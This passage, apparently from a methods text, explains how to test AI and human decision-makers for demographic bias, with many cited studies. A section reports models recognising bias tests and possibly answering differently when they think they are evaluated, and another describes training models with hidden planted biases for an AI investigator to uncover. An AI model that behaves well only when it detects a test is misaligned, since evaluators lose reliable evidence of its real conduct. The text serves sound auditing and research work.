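In both experiments, the researchers detected the bias by varying something that should not have mattered, such as the price mentioned. The instruction only reduced the bias. If a panel changes its mind after hearing a devil's advocate, an observer can't tell whether the panel has corrected a bias, heard a good argument or given in to pressure.

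To measure both the bias and the effect of a challenge, a tester can combine the two. In the earlier example of car-repair estimates, the tester could assign the "consider the opposite" instruction at random as well as the owner's name. The average estimates might be:

| | Owner A | Owner B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No instruction** | £2,500 | £2,700 | £200 |
| **Instruction** | £2,540 | £2,620 | £80 |

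Here the instruction reduced the bias by £120. That reduction is the difference between two gaps, each measured with half the assessors, so measuring it as precisely as a single gap using all of them takes about four times as many assessors.

Dissenters can help find biases nobody has listed. For example, one member of a hiring panel might object that the others would have excused a candidate's employment gap if the candidate had gone to a better-known university. The tester can then vary the university in the next set of CVs.

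## How the form of the test changes the answer

After choosing which factor to vary, a tester still has to decide how to pose the question. The landlord's model could score Todd's and Darnell's letters separately, or compare them and pick one. The instructions could allow or forbid a tie, and they could be two lines long or include the landlord's full guidance. Each of these choices can change the size of a measured bias, and some can reverse its direction.

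### One at a time or side by side

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. Only the names signalled race and gender. In one format, the model rated a single appeal's priority from 1 to 5. In the others, it received two, four or five appeals together and either ranked them or divided $10,000 among them.

When the models rated appeals one at a time, they scored minority claimants higher than white ones, by 0.09 points for Black names, 0.06 for Hispanic names and 0.05 for Asian names. When they ranked appeals, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below white ones, or about one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 positions below, which could be chance, and Black claimants showed no clear difference. The reversal is therefore clear only for Asian names. All these gaps are small, and the reason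 for needing help mattered far more. When the models divided the money, they gave $469 more to people in trouble through no fault of their own than to people whose own choices had caused the problem.

Forcing a choice between two options can turn a tiny preference into a large gap. Suppose a model's calculations put Todd's letter a fifth of a point above Darnell's on a scale of 100. If the model scores the letters separately in whole points, both may get 70. If it has to choose the better letter, Todd may win every time. The forced choice shows which letter the model prefers but greatly exaggerates how much the preference matters, because a fifth of a point would seldom decide between letters of different quality.

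In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same questions in two forms, comparing people side by side or judging each person separately. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose between a man and a woman for something desirable, it picked the woman 77 percentage points more often. When it answered yes or no about each person separately, there was almost no gap. The two forms did not produce significantly different results when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. Step-by-step reasoning widened the gaps in side-by-side comparisons, and without it Llama's gap was 24 points. Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend that researchers use comparisons as a stress test and that people who deploy models avoid them where possible.

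The result also depends on the kind of answer the test requests. Lukk cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among job candidates but assigned them lower salaries than equally qualified men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found that all five models it tested gave salary estimates 1 to 3 per cent higher for men. Part of that gap came from the adjectives in the résumés, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. With identical adjectives, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts.

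### Allowing ties

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine models compare résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests, which hinted at ethnic background. Seven of the nine models called at least 94 per cent of the pairs equal when the instructions allowed ties. When the instructions forbade them, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. They also selected minority candidates only 39 per cent as often as Anglo ones (a selection ratio of 0.39).

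Chen and Xiao call that ratio spurious because it disappeared once the models could declare a tie. Calling it spurious may go too far, since a tie can hide a slight preference. But a gap that appears only when a model must choose between near-identical candidates is weak evidence of a bias that would affect candidates of different quality.

Discarding the ties can also mislead. When Marcuzzi and colleagues let Llama 3.1 70B decline to answer, it declined 91.9 per cent of the choices between a man and a woman. When it did choose, it chose women more often than men, by 32.6 points. Over all its answers, the gap was 2.6 points (0.081 × 32.6), compared with 77 when it had to choose. A tester should report the share of ties along with both gaps. If the real system has to pick one person, as when a landlord has a single flat, the test should force a choice.

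### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran used 40,726 requests to test whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles per domain and put the same 40 names on every profile. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed.

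Ranking one profile under four names makes the purpose of the test obvious. To disguise it, the researchers used four profiles of different quality and rotated the names, in a pattern like this:

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 | Profile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| **Prompt 2** | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| **Prompt 3** | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
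| **Prompt 4** | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

Each group gets each profile once over the four prompts, so differences in profile quality cancel out, but no single prompt contains a matched pair. The researchers balanced the order of the candidates in the same way. They also ran placebo prompts, which used the same rotation with four names from a single race and gender. Any gap between the arbitrary groups in those prompts is an error in the test.

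None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in three domains and three formats. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white ones, and the margin of error extended only to about half a point.

To check whether the test could have missed effects as small as Lukk's, the researchers planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings. Their analysis recovered a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. The disputed effects are in that lower range, so the test could have missed them.

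Equivalence tests provide better evidence. In all three domains, the ratings data rule out an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's 0.09 points. A smaller advantage remains plausible, since the estimates were 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, and each would have been significant had it been the only test. For rankings, extra hiring data put any gap between Black and white applicants below 0.052 positions, smaller than Lukk's 0.067. The ranking tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of Lukk's size is still possible in those two domains.

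The exclusion for hiring is also limited because it rests on Vohra and Ravikiran's main test and extra hiring data, which both concerned Black applicants. Lukk's 0.067 was a penalty against Asian claimants, and Lukk found no ranking penalty against Black claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran's results for Asian applicants also showed no reversal, but they were too imprecise to rule out one as small as Lukk's.

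When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's appeals on their five models, the gaps were in the same directions as Lukk's but did not differ significantly from zero. Something about the aid appeals may produce the reversal, or Lukk's rule against ties may contribute to it. The agreement in direction could also be due to chance.

### Who comes first

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped, so women came first half the time. The models chose the woman in 56.4 per cent of cases and the first-listed candidate in 57.2 per cent.

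If these two effects add together, a woman listed first would win 50 + 6.4 + 7.2, or 63.6 per cent of the time, and a woman listed second would win 49.2 per cent. A tester who always listed the man first would therefore have found almost no bias, while one who always listed the woman first would have found about twice the real bias.

The type of outcome also mattered. When the models chose someone for a layoff, an eviction or another unwelcome outcome, they picked men 51.3 per cent of the time, and order had little or no effect. A test of promotions alone would be a poor guide to how the same models handle layoffs.

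In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved rank by 0.11 positions. That is about twice the largest demographic gap, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that order matters more than demographics. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found the opposite order effect in other models. All four of their models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of the four picked it less than half the time when it came first.

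Testers should therefore run every comparison in both orders, average the results and report how often the winner changes. Averaging removes the effect of order from the gap between groups. But if a model nearly always picks the first candidate, the average gap will be close to zero even if the model would favor one group on a question where order mattered less, so the test will reveal little about bias.

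An advantage for the first-listed candidate is a bias, because order should not matter. It can also favor some groups over others. If a landlord's software lists applicants alphabetically, for example, the advantage goes to groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet.

### Bare prompts and realistic ones

Minor rewording made little difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's study. Under one reworded instruction, profiles with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with white names 3.43, but the researchers then noticed that their schedule had put the Black names on weaker profiles. When they compared results on the same profiles, the rewording had almost no effect on the gap. Having the models submit decisions through a software function, as an automated system might, made no clear difference either.

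Adding realistic detail can change the result much more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and had them decide whom to interview. With bare prompts, the gaps between demographic groups were close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

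Asking those three models to reason before deciding removed the gap. Telling the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates then brought it back, although the researchers had to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Gaps across the study reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Race and gender never appeared in the written reasoning.

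The cause is unclear. A stricter standard may put more candidates near the cut-off, where a slight preference changes the decision, but that does not explain why a company description alone has an effect. Karvonen and Marks suspected the phrases about diversity in Meta's description, but the gap remained after they deleted those phrases.

The researchers did find good evidence that the models were responding to race. Several models favoured résumés that mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college over résumés that mentioned one at a mostly white college. The colleges might differ in prestige as well as race, but the gap largely disappeared when the researchers neutralised the models' internal signals for race and gender, which they had identified from unrelated examples.

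Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts were deliberately minimal, so their null results do not conflict with these findings. A model that treats applicants equally when given a two-line instruction can still treat them unequally when given a real employer's page of guidance.

### When the test looks like a test

Lukk's models behaved very differently when the appeals in a prompt were identical except for the names. The typical model then split the $10,000 equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, it split the money equally in only 2 per cent of the prompts about race, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. (That average ignores which group gained, so random variation inflates it, probably more so when the appeals differ.)

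One explanation Lukk offers is that the models detect an obvious bias test and give the socially desirable answer. Another is that an equal split is the right answer to identical appeals. As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran presented one profile under four names from the same group, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods. The models tied these candidates 100 per cent of the time, as they did when the names signalled four races. The ties are therefore not specific to race, and they do not show whether the models would favour a group when the applications differ.

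To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier prompt in a new session and asked what the prompt was for. One version of the question offered five answers, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias". The other let the model answer in its own words. This is how often the models described the prompt as a fairness test:

| Prompt | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
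| Same profile, four races | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different profiles, four races (disguised) | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, one race (placebo) | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question overstates recognition. The placebo prompts did not compare races or sexes, but the models called 74 per cent of them fairness tests when the question suggested that answer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of 20 questions for measuring recognition, has the same problem. Seventeen of its questions mention evaluation directly, which may prompt the answer, so the other three ask about features such as whether the conversation seems spontaneous.

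A model's answers may understate how well it recognizes tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six open models differed between tests and ordinary use, but that their outputs only partly reflected the difference. This internal difference does not necessarily affect a model's decisions, though. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that several measures of recognition were mostly unrelated to one another, so a single recognition rate is weak evidence of how well a model recognizes tests in general.

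Some evidence suggests that test-like prompts change the answers. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, measured which pronouns six models would use for people with features such as long hair or a moustache. When the prompt read like a test question or mentioned gender, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely. But some prompts asked for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word", which changes the question. The models may have recognized a test, but that is only one possible explanation.

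Employers can become suspicious too, even if the tester varies the wording of the letters and spaces them out. An employer who suspects a test may answer both letters or neither. If a share s of employers do this, and they would otherwise have behaved like the rest, then

measured gap = (1 − s) × gap without suspicion

If the true gap is 3 points, but a fifth of employers suspect a test and so treat both applicants alike, the tester would measure a gap of 2.4 points. Suspicion can also create a false gap if the second letter makes employers suspect a test and the same group always writes second, so the order must be random.

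Testers cannot easily tell how many employers were suspicious, because an employer who recognizes a fictitious application usually has no reason to report it. The fingerprint analysts in Houston, by contrast, had a reward for reporting suspected tests. Sending one application to each employer removes the main clue, but the tester then needs more employers because the comparison is no longer within pairs. If each job receives several pairs, the tester can compare the gap in the first pair with the gap in later ones. If the gap shrinks, employers may be becoming suspicious, or the vacancies may just be filling up. Spacing out the applications makes no difference with a model that keeps no memory between requests, so the tester has to remove the clues from the prompt itself.

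### Which formats to test

Testers should first use the format the deployed system uses, for the same reason they copy its instructions and settings. If the system turns scores into invitations, they should record both. A yes-or-no answer can hide a change in score. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time. A bias of that size would not affect a yes-or-no shortlist, but it could keep the candidate from getting an interview if the employer later decided to see only the highest scorers.

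People change how they use these systems, so at least one other format is worth testing. A landlord whose model scores letters one at a time might start asking it for the three best letters from each day's batch. The tester can prepare for that with disguised rankings of letters that differ in quality, rotating the names and the order and allowing ties. The plan should name both formats. If only the ranking shows a bias, the landlord can keep scoring letters one at a time, but should fix the problem and test again before switching to ranking.

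## Testing the test against a known bias

Suppose the landlord tests the scoring model and finds no gap between the scores for Todd's letters and Darnell's. The model may be treating them alike, or it may never have picked up race from the names, in which case the test could not have found a bias. The test itself can also produce a gap. The result alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the tester has to try the test on cases where it is already known whether there is bias.

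The tester can plant a bias and see whether the test finds it, then run a placebo comparison, which should show no bias. The next checks are whether the results agree with other methods, whether other people can repeat them, and whether they predict real decisions, which is the hardest check to arrange.

Before any of these, the tester should check that the model responds to a factor that should affect its decision. A CV screener that scores at random treats every group alike, so it can pass a bias test. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), on AI résumé screening, makes the general point that a fairness result can't be interpreted until the tool is known to be reliable and valid. The landlord could delete the income from some letters and see whether their scores fall.

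### Sensitivity and false alarms

A test's sensitivity is the share of biased systems that it flags. Its false alarm rate is the share of unbiased systems that it flags. Suppose a regulator tests 100 systems, 20 of them biased, with a test that catches 80 per cent of biased systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased** | 16 | 4 |
| **Unbiased** | 4 | 76 |

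One flagged system in five is unbiased, although the false alarm rate is only 5 per cent. Among the 80 cleared systems, four are biased. In general,

share of flags that are correct = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, f the false alarm rate and p the share of systems that are biased. If only two of the 100 systems were biased, the same test would produce about 1.6 correct flags and 4.9 false ones, so three-quarters of its accusations would be wrong.

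Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more biased systems but also flags more unbiased ones. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends setting the threshold separately for each deployment, because a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another. The rates of correct and false flags are also hard to estimate precisely from few trials. A test that finds 16 of 20 planted biases has a measured sensitivity of 80 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent.

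### Planting a bias

The easiest way to plant a bias is to alter the recorded decisions. If the landlord's model accepts 45 per cent of the letters with Black names, a program can turn one in nine of those acceptances into a refusal, which lowers the rate by 5 points. The tester repeats this many times with different random refusals and counts how often the analysis detects the change. This checks the statistics and the sample size, but not whether the model notices the names, because the program reads each letter's group from the tester's records. Vohra and Ravikiran planted their gaps in the rankings this way.

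Training a bias into a model checks more of the process. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, trained a hate-speech detector on comments after flipping the labels of those that targeted a marginalised group. They measured accuracy as the probability that the detector scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The flipped labels created an accuracy gap of about 0.14 between dominant and marginalised groups. They then compared how many comments an outside auditor would need to submit to measure the gap.

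The BAFA method starts with a small sample from each group. It trains two small stand-in models to reproduce the detector's scores on that sample, one with the largest gap it can find and the other with the smallest. The detector's real gap should lie between the two. BAFA then sends the detector the comments on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains the stand-ins on the new scores, and repeats until their gaps are close together. A variant chooses comments by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that here also considers how varied the texts are.

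The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below the stated limit:

| Method | Planted gap, error below 0.02 | Planted gap, error below 0.05 | Natural gap, error below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA, by disagreement | 144 | 80 | 340 |
| BAFA, by Bayesian optimisation | 256 | 132 | 356 |
| Stand-in models with a stratified sample | 457 | 137 | 512 |
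| Bayesian optimisation alone | 1,204 | 356 | 772 |
| Stratified random sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 |
| Sampling by a statistical power formula | 8,436 | 932 | 5,396 |

At the stricter limit, stratified sampling needed about 41 times as many queries as BAFA to measure the planted gap. That ratio is imprecise because the 95 per cent interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

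The last column comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies. It had no planted bias, and its accuracy for men and women differed by only 0.02 to 0.045. BAFA's advantage fell to about five times. Even an error of 0.02 is large relative to a gap that small, and at the looser limit of 0.05, an auditor who always answered "no gap" would pass without sending any queries. The planted-bias test shows that BAFA can measure a severe gap with few queries, but it is weaker evidence that BAFA can establish a slight one.

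### Three biases hidden in medical models

BAFA's auditor knows which groups to compare. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested whether an investigator could find a bias without being told what it was. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients.

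Many attempts to give a model a known bias failed. A model counted as biased only if it chose the biased answer often for the target group and much less often for other patients. For age and race, this meant at least 60 per cent of the time for the target group and at most 30 per cent for other patients. Only 163 of 603 candidates passed. Without this check, a tester would blame the test for missing biases that the models didn't have.

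The investigator was another AI model, Gemma 4 31B. It first saw ten of the medical model's answers, three of them about patients who triggered the bias. It could then write its own cases and question the model for up to 15 turns. A third model compared the investigator's conclusion with the true bias and scored it from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues report these scores rather than a percentage of biases found. Race was the easiest bias to identify, then gender, then age.

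The order matches how often the medical models' written reasoning revealed the bias. When the models chose the biased answer, their reasoning used the patient's race in 79 per cent of cases, gender in 44 per cent and age in 9 per cent. Across all the models, this rate correlated at 0.79 with the investigator's score, so much of the investigator's success seems to depend on the bias appearing in the written reasoning.

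The age bias was sizable. By the formula for paired tests, about 50 pairs would usually reveal a 30-point gap, if the tester thought to vary age. The investigator often stopped early, averaging 3.4 turns when it had no extra tools. One of those tools makes the medical model's internal activity more "honest", but it misled the investigator on one model with the age bias. The altered model mentioned lithium, a drug that appeared nowhere in the case, and the investigator pursued a theory about bipolar disorder without ever testing age.

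All 163 models had a planted bias, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would accuse an unbiased one.

### Side effects of planting

Careless training can damage a model in ways unrelated to the bias. When Wang and colleagues trained models to imitate the biased answers, the age-biased models kept only 74 per cent of the original model's medical accuracy. Models trained to prefer the biased answer over the alternative kept 88 per cent. Mixing in ordinary chat data, which other researchers had recommended as a safeguard, changed the models' style. With one set of chats, 11.1 per cent of their reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5 per cent in the original model.

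These side effects can make a bias harder or easier to find. An earlier set of models decided whether to buy a car, and training on bare yes-or-no answers left some of them unable to explain a decision, so an investigator learned less by asking. Narrow training can also leave traces in a model's internal activity that reveal what the training was for. A method that reads internal activity would then seem more effective than it is.

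Among the medical models, race-biased models that had kept more of their medical accuracy tended to be easier to investigate, while gender-biased models that had kept more of their general chat ability tended to be harder. The evidence for these links is thin. Only one of 60 correlations between a model's condition and the investigator's score remained significant after correction, and a correlation can't show that the damage caused the difference.

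A partial remedy is to average the trained model's weights with the original's. One age-biased model kept its full bias when the trained model made up 80 per cent of the mixture, and its medical accuracy improved as the original's share rose.

A planted bias may be unlike a natural one, even when it is planted carefully. The planted medical biases moved decisions by at least 30 points, whereas the 52 biases that the automated search found in ordinary models averaged 3.4 points. A planted bias also has a single trigger, while a natural one may depend on a combination of name, neighbourhood and writing style. Missing a planted bias is therefore strong evidence that a test is weak, but finding one is only modest evidence that the test would catch a natural bias. Testers can make planted biases more like natural ones by making them as small as the smallest bias that would matter and by using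 several training methods. Someone else should plant the biases and include some unaltered models, so that the tester doesn't know which models were altered.

Planting a bias in human decision-makers is much harder. The mock cases at the Houston laboratory, for example, have a known answer but no known bias.

### Comparisons that should show nothing

A test that flagged every system would find every planted bias, but a placebo comparison would reveal its false alarms. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) ran a bias detector on image models trained with and without a misleading cue. In the models trained without it, nothing scored above the alarm threshold of 0.7, so the detector raised no false alarms on those images. The threshold still needs checking on other images.

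With people, the tester can send two applicants from the same group. The workshop at which Altonji spoke recommended this for housing, and HUD tried it in Baltimore and Miami. Three testers asked about each advertised home, two of them of the same race. HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* gives preliminary results, including these for Black and white renters:

| | White tester favoured | Black tester favoured | Comparable rate for two testers of the same race |
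|---|---|---|---|
| Told the home was available | 8.5% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| Inspected the home | 8.5% | 10.6% | 6.3% |
| Offered rental incentives | 12.0% | 12.0% | 8.5% |
| Invited to apply | 10.6% | 24.6% | 15.5% |

Pairs of testers of the same race received different answers about availability more often than pairs of different races did. Chance alone could therefore explain the first row. HUD suggests that agents may take more care to be consistent when a Black and a white customer visit soon after each other.

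In the last row, agents invited only the Black tester to apply more often than accidents would explain, so a net gap that treats all such cases as accidents would be wrong. For most outcomes, however, agents favoured the minority tester at close to the same-race rate, which supports using the net gap. Each figure is based on only about 70 tests.

A correspondence study can do the same by sending some employers two letters under white names.

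### Agreement between methods

If two methods measure the same bias, they should broadly agree on which systems have more of it. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten tests of gender bias about occupations and ran them on ten leading models. On two, the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. The researchers compared the rankings from the other eight using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and near 0 when they don't agree. W was 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12. The comparison was large enough to rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

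To check whether the models had been too alike to rank, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. Several tests then gave more consistent results between the two halves of their questions, but the tests still didn't agree with each other. Among the six weaker models alone, W was only 0.11.

The tests probably disagree because they measure different behaviours. Results leaned towards women in two tests that forced a choice or a verdict on a statement, but towards male stereotypes in tests that examined the models' free writing or whom they took a pronoun to mean. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove that any of the tests is faulty, but a buyer can't conclude from one test's ranking that one model is less biased than another in general. A fairer check would compare methods aimed at the same decision, such as two ways of testing a CV shortlist.

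Guey and colleagues also overstate their results when they report that all eight tests detected bias. They averaged the absolute values of the models' scores, so even random scores would average above zero. For one test, the signed average was 0.00. A placebo run would have shown how large the average of absolute values gets by chance.

### Repetition

A test should give similar results with fresh questions. Guey and colleagues split each test's questions in half and compared how the two halves ranked the models. The hiring test, with 12 questions, had a reliability of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. A standard formula estimates how many questions would raise the reliability from r to a target t:

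questions needed = current number × t(1 − r) / (r(1 − t))

The hiring test would need about 38 questions to reach a target reliability of 0.8. A 32-question test with a reliability of 0.11 would need about 1,000. These figures are rough because the reliabilities are very uncertain.

An AI investigator should repeat its work too. Wang and colleagues ran an investigator five times on a car-buying model with a planted rule about fuel economy, the interior and horsepower. It never found the full rule, and it described a different one almost every time. Its descriptions predicted between 47 and 87 per cent of the model's other decisions. It correctly identified a simpler rule all five times.

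Other researchers should first try to reproduce the published result with the original materials, then change one thing at a time. Otherwise, a different result may come from how they rebuilt the test. Guey and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since they rebuilt all ten tests and did not check them against the originals' published scores.

### From callbacks to jobs

Even a test that passes all these checks may measure something that matters little in practice. Most résumé experiments measure only callbacks, though what applicants want is the job. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2020) combines experiments that followed applicants through to job offers. The 2018 working paper covers 12 studies and more than 8,300 applications. Majority applicants received 52 per cent more callbacks than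 comparable minority applicants, and 128 per cent more job offers. Among people called back, majority applicants were therefore roughly 50 per cent more likely to get an offer (2.28 / 1.52 = 1.5).

Callback gaps therefore correctly show the direction of discrimination but understate the total. Quillian and colleagues found no correlation between discrimination at the callback and the additional discrimination after it, so callback gaps are a poor guide to what happens later. With 12 studies, only a correlation of about 0.6 or more would be clearly distinguishable from zero, so a moderate link remains possible. An employer with a small callback gap still can't assume that its interviews are fair.

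Testers who apply in person can measure job offers directly. In New York, the sociologist Bart Bonikowski and colleagues sent matched white, Black and Latino applicants with equivalent résumés to hundreds of entry-level jobs. Black applicants were half as likely as white applicants to receive a callback or an offer. Black and Latino applicants with clean records did no better than white applicants just out of prison.

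Ratings collected outside the experiments can also predict callback gaps. *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates* (Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues, 2024) found that ratings of how warm and competent people seem predicted callbacks in North American studies. This makes it less likely that the gaps are a quirk of particular letters, but it does not show whether the ratings predict actual hires.

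An employer that uses an AI screener can check the link more directly by rerunning last year's real applications with the names changed, using the same model, settings and cut-off, and counting how many people would have moved on or off the shortlist. It then needs to find out how often recruiters followed the shortlist, because biased scores that nobody used would not have affected who was hired.

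## Biases these tests cannot show

An employer can rerun last year's applications with the names changed to find out whether its screener responds to names. But this test can't detect earlier discrimination by other people that may have affected an applicant's schooling, work history or credit record, because these are the same in both versions of the application.

### What matching removes

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B are equally able. Companies that offer internships prefer group A, and take 60 of its members but only 40 from group B. All 200 people then apply to an employer who ignores group membership, and who hires half of the applicants with an internship and a fifth of those without:

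| | Hired with an internship | Hired without one | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 30 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 38 |
| **Group B** | 20 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 32 |

A tester who sends this employer matched CVs lists an internship on both or on neither, and correctly finds no gap, even though Group B ends up 6 points behind.

A paired test can also miss bias that works through a proxy, a detail that tends to go with group membership, such as a postcode. If a landlord's program marks down certain postcodes, it marks down both letters in any pair that shares one, so the test shows no difference. The tester could vary the postcode as well, but would then have to argue that postcodes shouldn't affect the decision.

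Suppose the employer is also biased against group B, and hires 45 per cent of the group's members with an internship and 15 per cent of those without. Only 27 group B members get jobs. The gap between the groups is 11 points, but a paired test detects only 5 of those points.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) name these parts in *Systemic Discrimination*. The 5 points are direct discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats two groups differently even though everything else it can see is the same. The other 6 points are systemic discrimination, which comes from direct discrimination in other decisions, in this case the internships. Together they make up total discrimination.

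To calculate the systemic part, the researcher applies one group's rule to both groups. Under the employer's rule for group A, 38 members of A and 32 of B would be hired, which gives the 6 points. (Using the rule for group B gives the same answer here, but it wouldn't if the employer's bias were stronger against applicants without internships.)

Researchers also have to choose how far back to look. In a 2024 draft, Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented clinic, where a nurse records each patient's history and a doctor reads the notes before deciding whether to recommend cancer screening. Three economists study the clinic and reach different conclusions:

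| What the economist holds equal | Who is recommended for screening more often |
|---|---|
| The nurse's notes and what patients tell the doctor | Black patients, somewhat |
| What patients tell the nurse and the doctor | White patients, slightly |
| Whether the patient has cancer | White patients, by a wide margin |

The nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language. The doctors partly allow for this, so when the notes are identical, they recommend screening less often for white patients. Black patients are also less likely to know their family's medical history, so the doctors have poorer information about them. All three results can be correct, but someone who saw only the comparison with identical notes would conclude that the clinic was biased against white patients, and would not learn that it was missing more cancers among Black patients.

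Bohren and colleagues propose an "iterated audit", which measures direct discrimination at each stage and how the result of one stage affects the next. They tried it on vacancies at car companies, where Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gaps. Among applicants with no work experience, the callback rate was 13 percentage points, or 90 per cent, higher for those with white names. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was 4 points. Having had a job raised the callback rate by 10 points, so discrimination against beginners also reduced their chances of later callbacks.

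The researchers then estimated how many applicants of each race would have obtained that first job. They counted local vacancies and asked hiring managers how often a callback leads to employment. By this estimate, about half of the total discrimination against applicants in the second round was systemic, and a standard correspondence study would have missed it. The estimate is less reliable than a callback gap because it depends on the managers' answers. The companies were also chosen for their large gaps, so they poorly represent employers in general.

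Systemic discrimination was lower where suitable vacancies were very scarce or very plentiful, perhaps because the gap in experience is small after very few or very many applications. If each application gives a white beginner a 10 per cent chance of a job and a Black beginner a 5 per cent chance, the gap in their chances of having found work is 5 percentage points after one application, about 26 after 15, and less than 1 after 100.

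The other experiment tested recommendation letters for jobs in science and engineering. A language model wrote letters for fictitious candidates, and it described men and women differently. Hiring managers then rated three sets of applications: male names with the letters written for men, female names with those same letters, and female names with the letters written for women. The managers assigned 21 per cent higher pay to the first set than to the third. The first two sets differed only in the name, and the gaps in pay and hiring between them were not statistically significant. A paired test that held the letter fixed could therefore have found no bias in these managers, even though women with the letters written for women did much worse. Because a model wrote the letters, the size of the effect may differ for letters written by people.

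### Counting outcomes by group

An audit of group outcomes takes the opposite approach and matches nothing. It counts how many people in each group a process selects. The usual measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, American agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

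In the internship example, the employer who ignores group membership passes with a ratio of 32 / 38, or 0.84, and the biased employer fails with 27 / 38, or 0.71. But if each group had received 50 of the internships, the same biased employer would have hired 35 members of group A and 30 of group B, and passed with 0.86. An employer can therefore pass the threshold even when a paired test would detect its bias.

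The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A process that accepts 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another has a high ratio of 0.92, although it rejects the second group five times as often. With small numbers, a low ratio may be due to chance. If a process selects three out of ten people from one group and five out of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but a difference that size is common in such small samples even when there is no bias.

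### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and by race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that figure, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

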